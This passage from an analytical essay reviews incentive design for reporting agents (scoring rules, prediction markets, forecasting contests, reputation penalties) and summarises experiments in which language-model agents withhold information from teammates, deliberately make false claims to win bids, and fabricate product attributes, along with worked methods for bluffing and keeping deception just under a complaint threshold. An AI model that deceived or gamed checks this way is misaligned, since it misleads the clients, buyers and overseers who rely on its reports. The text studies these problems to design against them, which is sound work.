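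But a rule that rewards effort may not reward an agent for telling others everything it has found. Suppose the agent investigates ten even-odds questions, and the investigation settles each one with probability 10%. If the designer averages ten V-shaped scores, investigating raises the agent's expected score by 0.05. If the agent may choose afterwards which question counts, the increase is 0.33, because the agent will probably have settled at least one. Li and colleagues recommend rules of the second kind, which they developed for students who grade each other's work. Under such a rule, however, an agent that has settled three questions has a reason to report only one of the answers.

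### Two agents with a signal each

Suppose a ship is equally likely to be late or on time, and the port agent and the weather agent each have a signal about it that is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Before they report to the planner, each can send its signal to the other. An agent's expected score is 79 out of 100 with one signal and 81.9 with both.

| | Reward: own score | Reward: own score minus the other's |
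|---|---|---|
| Neither agent sends | 79 | 0 |
| Only this agent sends | 79 | −2.9 |
| Only the other agent sends | 81.9 | +2.9 |
| Both send | 81.9 | 0 |

If an agent's reputation is its own score, it neither gains nor loses by sending information, though both agents would be better off if both sent. If reputation depends on knowing more than the other agent, an agent that sends loses 2.9 points whatever the other agent does, so neither sends. Weighted-score wagering also discourages sending, because it rewards agents for beating the average.

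The wholesaler could make the agents share, but they may then buy fewer signals. Suppose a signal costs 3 points. If each agent is rewarded for its own score, one agent buys a signal, because the first is worth 4 points. The other gets that signal for free and doesn't buy a second, which would add only 2.9 points. If the agents are rewarded for their scores relative to each other, neither buys, because a buyer spends 3 points and gains no lead.

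Withholding information from each other matters less if both agents report their probabilities to a planner that combines them, because the planner can then recover what they withheld. It matters a lot if the agents have to act on their own information, or if one of them writes the summary that everybody else reads.

### Delay and bluffing in prediction markets

Under Hanson's market scoring rule, an agent can earn only by publishing an estimate that all the others can see, which seems to close this gap. But an agent with more than one turn may gain by waiting or misleading the others, and *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) studies when it does.

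The smallest case where this matters has two agents and three turns, with one agent moving first and last. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) calls it the Alice-Bob-Alice market. Suppose a ship will be late only if the main crane is out of order and the wind is too strong for the other berth. Each has an independent 50% chance of being true, so the estimate starts at 25%. The port agent, who knows whether the crane is working, takes the first and third turns. The weather agent, who knows whether the wind is too strong, takes the second.

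If the port agent reports honestly at once, it moves the estimate to 50% when the crane is out and to 0% when it works. Under the quadratic score, it gains 0.0625 on average. The weather agent then knows about both the crane and the wind, and gains an average of 0.125. But if the port agent leaves the estimate at 25%, the weather agent can report only what it knows about the wind, and moves the estimate to 50% or 0%. The port agent then knows about both and gains an average of 0.125 on its last turn, twice what it would gain by reporting honestly at once.

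The port agent can do better still if the weather agent trusts it. Suppose the crane works, so the port agent knows that the ship will be on time. It moves the estimate to 50% anyway, as if the crane were out, and loses 0.1875 points. Half the time the wind is strong, and the weather agent moves the estimate to 100%. The port agent then corrects it to 0% and gains a full point. On average it gains 0.3125 points by bluffing, five times as much as by being honest. A weather agent that understands this won't simply believe the first report, so honest reporting isn't an equilibrium.

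The alarms from the original example give the opposite result. Under the quadratic score, the port agent's alarm is worth 0.028 if the port agent reports first and 0.025 if the weather agent has already reported its alarm, so the port agent loses a little by waiting. Chen and colleagues prove for the logarithmic market that truthful betting is the only equilibrium when the agents' signals are independent once the outcome is given, as the alarms are. Truthful betting isn't an equilibrium when the signals are independent without conditioning on the outcome, as the crane and the wind are. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) traces the difference to how the signals arise. Lateness generates both alarms, so each partly repeats the other, while the crane and the wind each provide a separate part of the answer.

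Chen and Waggoner (2017) generalise this in *Informational Substitutes*. Two signals are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known. For example, a barometer reading is less useful to a commuter who has already seen the clouds. Signals are complements if each is worth more once the other is known, like the dew point and the temperature, which predict rain well only in combination. Traders rush to reveal what they know in every equilibrium if their signals are substitutes in a strict sense, and delay as long as possible if the signals are complements in a strict sense.

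This is a problem for a designer, because combining complementary knowledge is one of the main reasons to have several agents. Chen and Waggoner find that a designer cannot always choose a scoring rule that makes given signals substitutes. They also find the same pattern of rushing and delay in models of question-and-answer forums and crowdsourcing contests.

Theorists are less sure how often agents would mislead each other rather than just delay. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) cites a restricted setting in which agents don't misreport in equilibrium even though the rules allow it. The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*, however, describes a mathematical model in which bluffing is profitable more often than researchers had thought. Both claims concern idealised traders, so we can't infer from them how often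 real traders bluff.

The designer can shrink the gains from later turns. Chen and colleagues show that, with such a discount, the market's estimate converges to the one that reflects all the agents' information. In the crane example, cutting the port agent's last-turn gain by more than half would make both waiting and bluffing worse than honesty. The discount also reduces the gain of an agent that has only just learned something, which weakens its reason to investigate in later turns.

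Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, identify three conditions that agents' beliefs must satisfy for agents to be truthful in ordinary scoring-rule markets. They consider these conditions hard to meet in practice and design markets that work without them. The operator of such a market may lose more in the worst case, and they prove that no smaller worst-case loss would be enough.

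### Language models that can share for free

In the left-hand column of the earlier table, sending neither helped nor hurt the sender. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tests what language models do in this situation. The agents have instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole system, but each agent's payoff comes only from its own tasks.

Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds. They start with 100 pieces of information split among them, and each agent always has two open tasks that need four pieces each. A public directory shows which agent holds each piece. In every round, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request truthfully and submits each finished task immediately completes 204 tasks, which serves as the optimum.

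The researchers ran each of eight models five times. To separate unwillingness from inability, they then tested two other versions. In one, the system made all the requests and the models had to answer them. In the other, the system answered all requests truthfully, so the models only had to ask and submit. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of the optimum, and the last is the change in completed tasks when senders got a bonus.

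| Model | Model does everything | System makes the requests | System answers the requests | Change with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | +75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | +10% |
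| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | +191% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | +20% |

OpenAI's o3 does nearly everything right when the system answers for it, but copies of o3 get almost nothing done when they have to answer each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro performs almost optimally when it only has to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash also answers well but is poor at asking. General ability, measured by ratings from a public leaderboard, had almost no correlation with performance, although eight models are too few to say much about that.

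The bonus was $1,000 for each piece of information an agent truthfully passed on, a tenth of what a task earns. It raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100 and gave clear gains for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The gain for o3-mini is less certain, and the changes for the other four models could be noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already sent 8% more pieces than other agents requested, and the bonus raised that surplus to 26%. The system cancelled duplicates, so agents couldn't earn more by resending the same piece.

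This is good evidence that a direct reward for sharing can induce sharing that a reward for using information doesn't. But even with the bonus, o3 answered only 69% of requests, up from 60%, and the bonus closed only about two-fifths of the gap between o3's output without it and its output when the system answered requests. Instructions to request what you need, send what others request and submit at once helped GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 more than the bonus did, raising their output by 99% and 78%. The same instructions raised o3's output by 83%, less than half the effect of the bonus.

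Another version hid the other agents' revenues, the public messages and the agent's own earlier notes. Output rose by 49% for GPT-5-mini and 22% for o3, and fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the uncertainty ranges for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 overlap with the original results. Because all three kinds of information were hidden at once, the results can't show which of them mattered.

The paper doesn't report separately how much of the missing information agents withheld and how much they falsified. Its response rate is the number of truthful answers per request, so silence, delay and false values all lower it. The agents' private notes suggest that withholding was common, at least for o3. The researchers' word search found talk of withholding, bargaining power or putting its own tasks first in 39% of o3's notes, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The search had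 no category for false values. In the appendix, a sample of one agent's record shows two colleagues supplying 71 and 66 for the same sales figure, so some falsification may have happened, but we can't tell how often from one sample.

The low scores may also not be due entirely to unwillingness. o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did much worse when the system made requests for them than when they made their own. They also submitted only 61% and 70% of the tasks for which they already had all the pieces, down from 95%, though even an agent that cares only about itself would submit those. The notes of o3-mini barely mention withholding. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed both models.

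Even o3 may have partly misunderstood the game. The printed instructions describe sending as a transfer and don't specify that the sender keeps its copy, though an agent could see this from its own list afterwards. In one note, o3 proposes to wait for replies before sending anything so that it can "retain what I need", which makes sense only if sending means losing the piece.

All eight models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced most of them, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. No replication with newer models seems to be public yet. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) studies a related problem, in which agents that see different parts of a maze exchange messages and then act. It builds on findings from 2025 that language-model agents don't reliably combine what each of them has observed. It suggests that agents need to recognise their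 own uncertainty and interpret that of others, and a bonus for sending messages wouldn't teach them to do that.

### Reputation for sharing, and limits on when to share

An agent that considers only its immediate payoff does best never to send information if sending reduces that payoff. Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed (2014), in *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents*, study agents that all estimate the same quantity and meet in random pairs. Suppose an agent gains 5 points by receiving an estimate and loses 2 by sending one. If both agents send, each ends up with 3 points. But whatever its partner does, an agent keeps 2 more points by not sending, so without any memory of past meetings neither sends and both gain nothing.

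Their remedy is a reputation for sharing. After each meeting, an agent updates its partner's score by

new score = r × old score + (1 − r) × (1 if the partner sent, 0 if not),

where r is between 0 and 1. The score can't fall below a small positive minimum, because otherwise a long run of refusals could end cooperation for good. Each agent then estimates the chance that its partner will send as the product of the two agents' scores for each other, on the theory that a partner sends less to those who have sent it little.

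Say r is 0.8 and both scores are 1. If the port agent refuses once, its score drops to 0.8, and so does the chance that the partner sends next time. Even if the port agent sends at every later meeting, its score recovers only gradually. Suppose it values each later meeting 10% less than the one before. By refusing, it loses about 3.2 points in estimates and saves 2, so sending is better. If an estimate were worth only 3 points, the loss would be 1.9 and refusing would be better. However, Yu and colleagues find that when sending takes a lot of resources, the network does better under this protocol than if everybody always shared, because agents stop sending estimates that aren't worth the resources.

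The protocol restores sharing but doesn't reward truth. An agent's score rises whenever it sends anything, and the model's agents have no option to send a false estimate. A language model that sent invented numbers would keep a perfect score. To prevent that, the designer would have to combine the protocol with a check of what the agents send, such as the bonus for truthful transfers, which worked only because the system knew the true values.

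Agents may have a reason to withhold information even when sending it is free. Hu and Duan (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop Learning Through Decentralized Communication Mechanisms*, model people who try hotels or routes of unknown quality and can share what they find on a platform. Short-sighted agents share truthfully, because they report after making their choice and have nothing to lose in that round. But they also stop looking as soon as anybody reports an option better than average. If all qualities between 0 and 1 are equally likely, ten such agents search for about one round on average. The platform can often do better by closing the channel at first, so each agent has to search alone.

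Far-sighted agents share too little. An agent that tells the others about a good hotel gives them a reason to stop looking, so it won't hear about a better one they might have found. In equilibrium, every agent withholds useful finds until the last opportunity to communicate. Until then, they all search for too long because each knows only its own results.

Hu and Duan's solution is to open the channel only once, at a well-chosen time. The agents still wait for the last opportunity to share, but it comes early enough for them to use what they hear. Some may stop searching shortly before the channel opens and wait for the others' results.

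At that moment an agent has nothing more to gain from the others' searching, and it neither gains nor loses by sharing. Hu and Duan assume that all the agents share, because everyone is then better off. The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* were in much the same position and were also told to cooperate, yet GPT-5-mini truthfully answered only 45% of requests. A designer who opens the channel once would be wise to add a small reward for sharing at that point, and will need a way to check whether what the agents share is true.

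## Whether competition for attention and rank leads agents to misreport

Agents rewarded for knowing more than each other have a reason to withhold information. Competition may also change what they report. The planner has limited attention, and only one agent can rank first, so an agent can gain by taking influence from a rival as well as by being accurate.

### Influence as a share of a fixed total

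Suppose the planner's estimate is a weighted average of the agents' probabilities. After each ship, the planner multiplies each agent's weight by the probability that agent gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, Bayarri and DeGroot (1989) study experts who want the largest possible weight after such an update. Ottaviani and Sørensen credit Bayarri and DeGroot's 1988 and 1989 papers with the first analysis of how experts manipulate reports to gain influence.

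For example, a newcomer might have a tiny weight and an established rival nearly all the rest. The newcomer believes the ship has an 80% chance of being on time, and the rival reports 90%. Because the rival's weight dominates the total, the update multiplies the newcomer's weight by roughly the probability the newcomer reported for the actual outcome, divided by the probability the rival reported.

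| Newcomer's probability for "on time" | Weight multiplied by, if on time | Weight multiplied by, if late | Expected multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.11 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 80% (honest) | 0.89 | 2 | 1.11 |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 2 |

On average, honesty raises the newcomer's weight by 11%, while claiming that the ship will certainly be late doubles its weight. The rival gave lateness only a 10% chance, so anyone who predicted it gains a lot of weight when it happens. The newcomer loses all its influence four times out of five, but if it cares only about its average weight, the rare success more than makes up for this.

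The update rule would distort reports even without a rival. If an agent's weight were multiplied by its stated probability, with no rescaling, the agent would claim that the ship was certain to be on time. Competition makes the newcomer misreport in the opposite direction, by backing the outcome it thinks unlikely.

An agent's incentive to misreport depends on how much weight it already has. With the same beliefs, an agent with less than about 5% of the weight does best by reporting 0%, while one with 10% of the weight reports 47%. An agent with half the weight reports 81%, which is almost honest, and one with nearly all of it reports 86%. The planner therefore gets the worst information from newcomers, which are also the agents it knows least about.

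An agent would report honestly if it wanted to maximize the expected logarithm of the ratio of its own weight to the others' combined weight. Each update changes that logarithm by the agent's logarithmic score minus a term it can't affect, and honest reports maximize the expected score because the logarithmic score is proper. But an agent that gets business in proportion to its weight wants to maximize its expected weight instead, so this argument doesn't guarantee that it will report honestly.

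### A single prize

Forecasting contests give the whole prize to the agent with the best score. Suppose eleven forecasters all believe an event has a 60% chance of happening. If they all report 60% and the organiser breaks ties at random, each has a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%. A forecaster who reports 100% while the others stay honest wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Exaggerating improves the forecaster's chance of winning even though the quadratic score is proper and the forecaster's expected score falls from 0.76 to 0.60.

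The others can exaggerate too. If all eleven reported 100%, they would tie whatever the outcome and each would again win 1 time in 11, but one of them could raise its chance to 40% by switching to 0%. Once seven report 100% and four report 0%, no forecaster has a reason to change its report. Each of the seven wins 8.6% of the time and each of the four 10%, and anyone who switched sides would win less often.

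The average of these eleven false reports is 64%, close to what everyone believes. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of truthful ones. They reply that more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts usually beat simple averages and can take advantage of truthful reports. A planner that consults only one or two agents also can't rely on errors cancelling out as they do across eleven.

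Even a small misreport can improve an agent's rank. If a ship's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 hours, three honest agents will all report the average, 15 hours, and each has a one-third chance of being closest. If one of them reports 14.9 hours instead, it is closest almost half the time. An evaluator would have great difficulty detecting such a small lie.

Some real contestants misreport their forecasts to improve their rank. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. Witkowski and colleagues report that he modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

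Witkowski and colleagues prove that no scoring formula can always make honesty strictly better than every other report in a contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner. With one yes-or-no event and the other agents' reports given, an agent's report can have only four results: the agent always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. The agent could hold infinitely many different beliefs about the event's probability, so some false reports must do just as well as the honest one.

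### Choosing the winner by lottery

Their solution is to let the scores determine each agent's chance of winning instead of the winner. With n agents and a proper score between 0 and 1,

chance of winning = (1 + own score − others' average score) / n.

The agents' chances of winning are never negative and always add up to 1. As under Hanson's market scoring rule, an agent can't affect the score subtracted from its own, so it has the best chance of winning if it reports honestly. In the example with eleven forecasters, an agent that alone reports 100% now lowers its chance of winning from 9.1% to 7.6%.

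An agent does best by reporting honestly even if it thinks the others know more than it does, or that the others' reports depend on the outcome. Weighted-score wagering didn't have this property, because other agents' stakes could change the size of the pot. The agent's attitude to risk doesn't affect whether honesty is best, because the agent can only win or lose.

But the lottery often fails to pick the best forecaster. With n agents, no agent's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among eleven wins at most 18% of the time. A better forecaster always has a higher chance than a worse one. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove under mild conditions that no other truthful contest picks the better forecaster more often.

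One proposal for contests with many events is to hold a separate lottery on each event and give the prize to the agent that wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of getting the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but this can take many events. For example, the port agent, with the alarm from the original example, might compete against an agent that knows only that 20% of ships are late. The alarm raises the port agent's average score by 0.028 points per ship, so it wins each lottery with probability 51.4% and needs about 3,500 ships to be 95% likely to take the prize. If both agents would report honestly even without the lotteries, adding up their scores would identify the better one with the same confidence after about 70 ships.

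This version also needs more assumptions. Information about one event must not change what an agent believes about the other events or the reports on them. A storm that delays every ship in a week would violate this assumption. The scores must be bounded, which rules out the logarithmic rule, and each agent must care only about its own chance of winning. The planner must also follow the result, as with any formula fixed in advance, even when a different agent has the best total score. If the agents expect the planner to consult that agent instead, they face the same incentives as in the original contest.

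### When relative reputation adds no distortion

Ottaviani and Sørensen reach a more reassuring result when an evaluator infers agents' ability. In their single-expert model, concern for reputation already distorts reports. They ask whether the distortion changes when several experts report at the same time and each also wants the others to look bad.

Competition doesn't change what experts report if two conditions hold. The experts' signals must be independent given the state and the experts' abilities. Each expert's payoff must also be an average of the values that expert places on the possible combinations of all the experts' abilities, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each combination is. Economists call such payoffs expected-utility or von Neumann–Morgenstern payoffs.

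Suppose the port agent's payoff is the probability that its own alarm is good minus the probability that the weather agent's is. Because the signals are independent, the planner learns nothing about the weather agent's ability from the port agent's report. The port agent also can't expect the weather agent's reputation to rise or fall, since a rational evaluator's beliefs don't change on average. The second part of the payoff is therefore a constant, and the port agent reports as if it were alone. In the earlier example, where 20% of ships were late, it would still deny its alarm, but no more often than before.

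A prize for the highest reputation violates the second condition because it depends on which of two probabilities is larger, not on an average over possible abilities. An agent just behind its rival wins nothing, as it would if it were far behind, so it has little reason to protect its reputation and a strong reason to gamble. Ottaviani and Sørensen say their result doesn't cover this case.

To see the difference, suppose a good alarm goes off for 80% of late ships and 10% of punctual ones, and a poor alarm for 40% and 20%. Both kinds are equally common, 20% of ships are late, and the port agent doesn't know which kind it has. If the planner believes the port agent, it will assign these probabilities to the alarm being good:

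| Port agent's report | Ship late | Ship on time |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 67% | 33% |
| No alarm | 25% | 53% |

When the alarm stays silent, the port agent puts the chance of lateness at 11%. It expects a reputation of 50% if it reports the silence and 37% if it invents an alarm. When the alarm goes off, the agent again does better by reporting it. Honesty is therefore best for an agent that cares about its expected reputation, or about the difference between its reputation and a rival's.

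Now suppose that next month the planner will consult only the agent with the higher reputation. The weather agent has a reputation of 60% and isn't reporting on this ship. The port agent can overtake the weather agent only with a correct alarm. If the port agent honestly reports silence, it is certain to lose, while an invented alarm gives it an 11% chance of winning. It therefore invents alarms, even though the signals and the planner's reasoning are the same as before.

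The first condition can also fail, because agents built on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, so one agent's report can reveal something about the quality of another's information. Ottaviani and Sørensen's result therefore gives much less assurance about a group of copies than about agents with separate models and data.

### Training on audience approval

Several experiments have put language models in competition for approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article, and twenty readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the message that the majority preferred, along with the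 reasoning that led to it. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict the readers' comments.

Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the source material. The table gives the results for the second version, counting misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False messages before training | False messages after training |
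|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. The paper's headline figures look larger partly because they are relative increases. The rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, for example, is given as 188.6%. Some also combine results from different runs, such as the 6.3% gain in sales, which comes from one version of Llama, and the accompanying 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which comes from the other.

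The evidence is strongest for Qwen on social media, where false posts rose from about 17 to 49 per 1,024. In sales, Qwen's increase was only about four pitches. People checked only 20 of the sales judgments, too few to rule out a small error rate that could explain that increase.

The results also depend on how the simulated readers are described. When the researchers described them by age, income and similar characteristics instead of by biography, the trained models again won more contests. Misrepresentation in sales again rose, by an average of 18%, but election disinformation did not change on average. Social media disinformation rose for one of the two versions of Qwen but fell for the other and for both versions of Llama.

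The gain in approval seems to extend to people. In a separate test, participants chose which of two product descriptions made them more likely to buy, and they preferred the trained Llama's to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that the false claims caused the improvement.

It is harder to tell whether the models were responding to an incentive. They were trained to imitate winning messages, not to weigh honesty against winning. If readers prefer confident, specific messages, a model trained this way will learn to write more confidently and specifically, and will probably make more claims that its source doesn't support. Readers' preferences would then cause these claims even if no model had learned that lying helps it win.

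Two results suggest that approval isn't the whole explanation. With the simpler training, Qwen's sales pitches won almost exactly half their contests against the untrained model, but its rate of misrepresentation still rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Llama gained approval on social media while its posts became more accurate. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of readers' choices from the effect of the training itself. If that copy also made more false claims, competition couldn't be the cause.

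### Learning from lost bids

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving the models' weights unchanged. Two agents bid for a contract, and a client, played by GPT-4o, chooses between them based on what they say. Each bidder has a profile of its true costs, skills and deadlines that the client can't see. In the published example, the client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other would charge $6,500 but needs 10 days, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants.

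After a session, one bidder learns whether it won, reflects on its strategy and rewrites its own instructions once. The table shows the results when the original instructions told bidders to emphasise their strengths and persuade the client but did not mention deception.

| Model | Bids won, before and after | Sessions with a false claim, before and after | False claims per session, before and after |
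|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.5 → 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.1 → 3.5 |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.3 → 3.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.0 → 3.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.5 → 3.8 |

The most important figures may be those from before the rewrite, when the models had not yet learned anything from winning or losing. All six already made false claims in at least 84% of sessions. Telling a model to win over a client that couldn't check its claims was enough to produce these rates. The rewrite increased deception slightly, but the rate had little room to rise.

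The false claims were mostly deliberate. In a smaller test with three of the models, the agents' notes after a neutral rewrite show that Gemini decided to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. When asked to judge their own statements, these agents identified all the deceptive ones. The instructions in this test explicitly allowed deception, so the results are weaker evidence about agents without that permission.

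The large rise in winning bids is harder to interpret. Before the rewrite, no model won more than 12% of its one-round bids in either position, although the client had to choose one of the two bidders. The paper doesn't explain who won the rest. Its definitions also imply that the share of one-round sessions with a false claim must equal the share of turns with one, but the paper reports 88% and 52% for Qwen. Some of the gain may also come from letting only one bidder revise its instructions.

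Ying and colleagues also told agents to compete honestly and warned them that being caught lying would ruin their reputation. Gemini then won every bid, and about 40% of its turns contained false claims, compared with 82% after a neutral rewrite. But it made more than five false claims per session, up from about four, concentrated in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret this increase as the more intense rhetoric that honesty requires, although their measure counts deceptive claims. The agents' original instructions still allowed them to deceive, which may explain the mixed results.

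When agents applied strategies learned in one scenario to nine new ones, those encouraged to deceive did best. Gemini and Qwen won every bid when encouraged to deceive, while Qwen won 67% with the honest advice. Deception has an advantage in this setting, where promising what suits the client works for almost any contract and nobody later finds out whether the bidder kept the promise.

The bidding experiment is better evidence of a response to incentives than the training experiment, because the agents explained their choices and changed their instructions after seeing the result. But both experiments always had two competitors, so neither shows how much competition contributed to the deception. A single seller facing a buyer who could refuse would also have a reason to exaggerate. A direct test would give the same agents the same information and vary only whether they are rewarded for their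 own accuracy or for coming first.

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and collect upvotes, would be a natural place to study competition for attention among many agents. Votes show which posts other agents reward, but not whether a post is truthful, which depends on what its author believed. A researcher could give some agents a fact, ask them about it in private, and compare their answers with what they post when votes are visible and when votes are hidden.

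## Whether a reputation penalty deters false claims that nobody can verify

The bidders who competed for a contract could promise anything, because nobody later compared the promise with the work. Many real platforms can't check sellers' claims either, but they do receive complaints from disappointed buyers. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a platform can make language-model merchants honest using only these complaints. Peer prediction doesn't fit this setting because it needs several agents reporting on related things, and each merchant describes its own product.

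### What the merchants know and what the platform sees

Each merchant is a language model that sells one product over several rounds. The product has a fixed set of true attributes, such as material and certifications, taken from a real brand's catalogue. The merchant sees some of these, along with its rivals' listings, its own star rating and its past sales, and chooses which attributes to advertise. The fabrication level f is the share of the attributes it adds that are fabricated, meaning that the product's full record doesn't support them.

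The platform never sees f. It sees only the complaint rate D:

D = p_det × H + p_false × (1 − H) + random noise.

The harm H is the merchant's fabrication level f multiplied by its exposure to buyers, which rises with its reputation. A misled buyer complains with probability p_det, and a satisfied buyer complains by mistake with probability p_false. If these probabilities are 60% and 5% and the merchant has full exposure, an honest merchant has a complaint rate of about 5%, and one with a fabrication level of 40% has a rate of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 27%.

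Reputation r lies between 0 and 1, and the merchant sees it as zero to five stars. After each round,

new r = r + ρ(1 − r) − penalty,

where ρ is the rate at which reputation recovers by itself. Fewer buyers choose a merchant with a low reputation. A fabricated attribute therefore attracts buyers now but may cost the merchant sales later.

### Why some complaints are free and others cost more

The simplest penalty is a constant c times the complaint rate. An honest merchant's reputation then settles where recovery balances the penalty, at 1 − c × p_false/ρ. If c is 1 and ρ is 0.2, the merchant ends up with 3.75 stars.

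Yang and colleagues use this penalty instead:

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

A merchant loses no stars as long as its complaint rate stays at or below the threshold τ. The platform sets τ at the rate of mistaken complaints plus a proportional margin m, so τ = (1 + m) × p_false. With a mistaken-complaint rate of 5% and a margin of 50%, τ is 7.5%, which is about the value in the experiments. An honest merchant that receives mistaken complaints at the average rate therefore keeps all five stars.

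Luck matters more for merchants with few buyers. An honest merchant with 200 buyers has a complaint rate above 7.5% only about 4% of the time, but one with 20 buyers exceeds that rate 26% of the time, because two mistaken complaints are enough.

The factor 1 + λr makes merchants with better reputations lose more reputation for each complaint above τ. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted merchants less, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. They set λ at 3.6, which means a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a merchant with no stars as about one with five. A five-star merchant therefore loses 4.6 times as much reputation per complaint above τ as a merchant with no stars. The platform can't estimate λ from complaints because it doesn't know which buyers were misled, so the designer has to assume a value.

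The threshold τ makes this correction incomplete. Suppose misled buyers complain 92% of the time about a merchant with no stars and 20% of the time about one with five. If both merchants have a fabrication level of 30% and full exposure, their complaint rates are 31.1% and 9.5%, or 23.6 and 2 percentage points above τ. Multiplying the 2 points by 4.6, the ratio of 92% to 20%, gives 9.2, so the five-star merchant's penalty is still less than half the other merchant's.

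### How much a calculating liar can hide

A liar that understands the rule fabricates just enough to keep its complaint rate at τ. Setting p_det × f + p_false × (1 − f) equal to (1 + m) × p_false gives

f* = m × p_false / (p_det − p_false).

With mistaken complaints at 5% and a margin of 50%, the liar can hide this much:

| Misled buyers who complain | Fabrication level without any penalty |
|---|---|
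| 60% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 7.5% or fewer | 100% |

The scheme fails when p_det falls to (1 + m) × p_false, which is 7.5% here. Raising c or λ wouldn't help, because both are multiplied by zero when complaints stay at or below τ. A smaller margin would leave less room for lies, but would penalise honest merchants for bad luck more often. Dellarocas's *Analyzing the economic efficiency of eBay-like online reputation reporting mechanisms* describes a related adjustment, in which people who read ratings have to be stricter if buyers rate sellers leniently. *Reputation mechanism design in online trading environments with pure moral hazard* finds that unfair bad ratings limit how efficient such a market can be, and that summarising a longer history doesn't raise the limit.

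Yang and colleagues calculate that the worst-case liar misleads 2.3% of buyers in their basic setting. This share rises to 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 12.5% if mistaken complaints rise from 5% to 20%.

These results depend on buyers eventually noticing that a claim was false. The paper gives "fully waterproof" and "organic" as examples of claims a merchant might invent. A buyer whose jacket leaks knows that it wasn't fully waterproof. A buyer of "organic" cotton may never find out whether it was organic, and then misled buyers complain no more often than buyers who were told the truth. The penalty therefore can't deter false claims that nobody can ever verify, though it can deter ones that the platform can't verify but buyers sometimes can.

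The platform also has to know how common mistaken complaints are. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating this from the merchants with the lowest complaint rates, which works if nearly honest merchants are the largest group. But if every merchant had a fabrication level of 60% and 60% of misled buyers complained, all the merchants would have complaint rates of about 38%. The platform would treat that as the rate of mistaken complaints and set τ at 57%, so fabrication levels up to 95% would go unpenalized.

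Language models were bad at exploiting the threshold. When Yang and colleagues explained it to merchants and told them to stay just below it, the merchants overshot, with fabrication levels of 47% to 77%, and their reputations fell sharply. They still misled 24% to 35% of buyers, at least ten times as many as a merchant that calculated perfectly would have.

### Results in the simulated market

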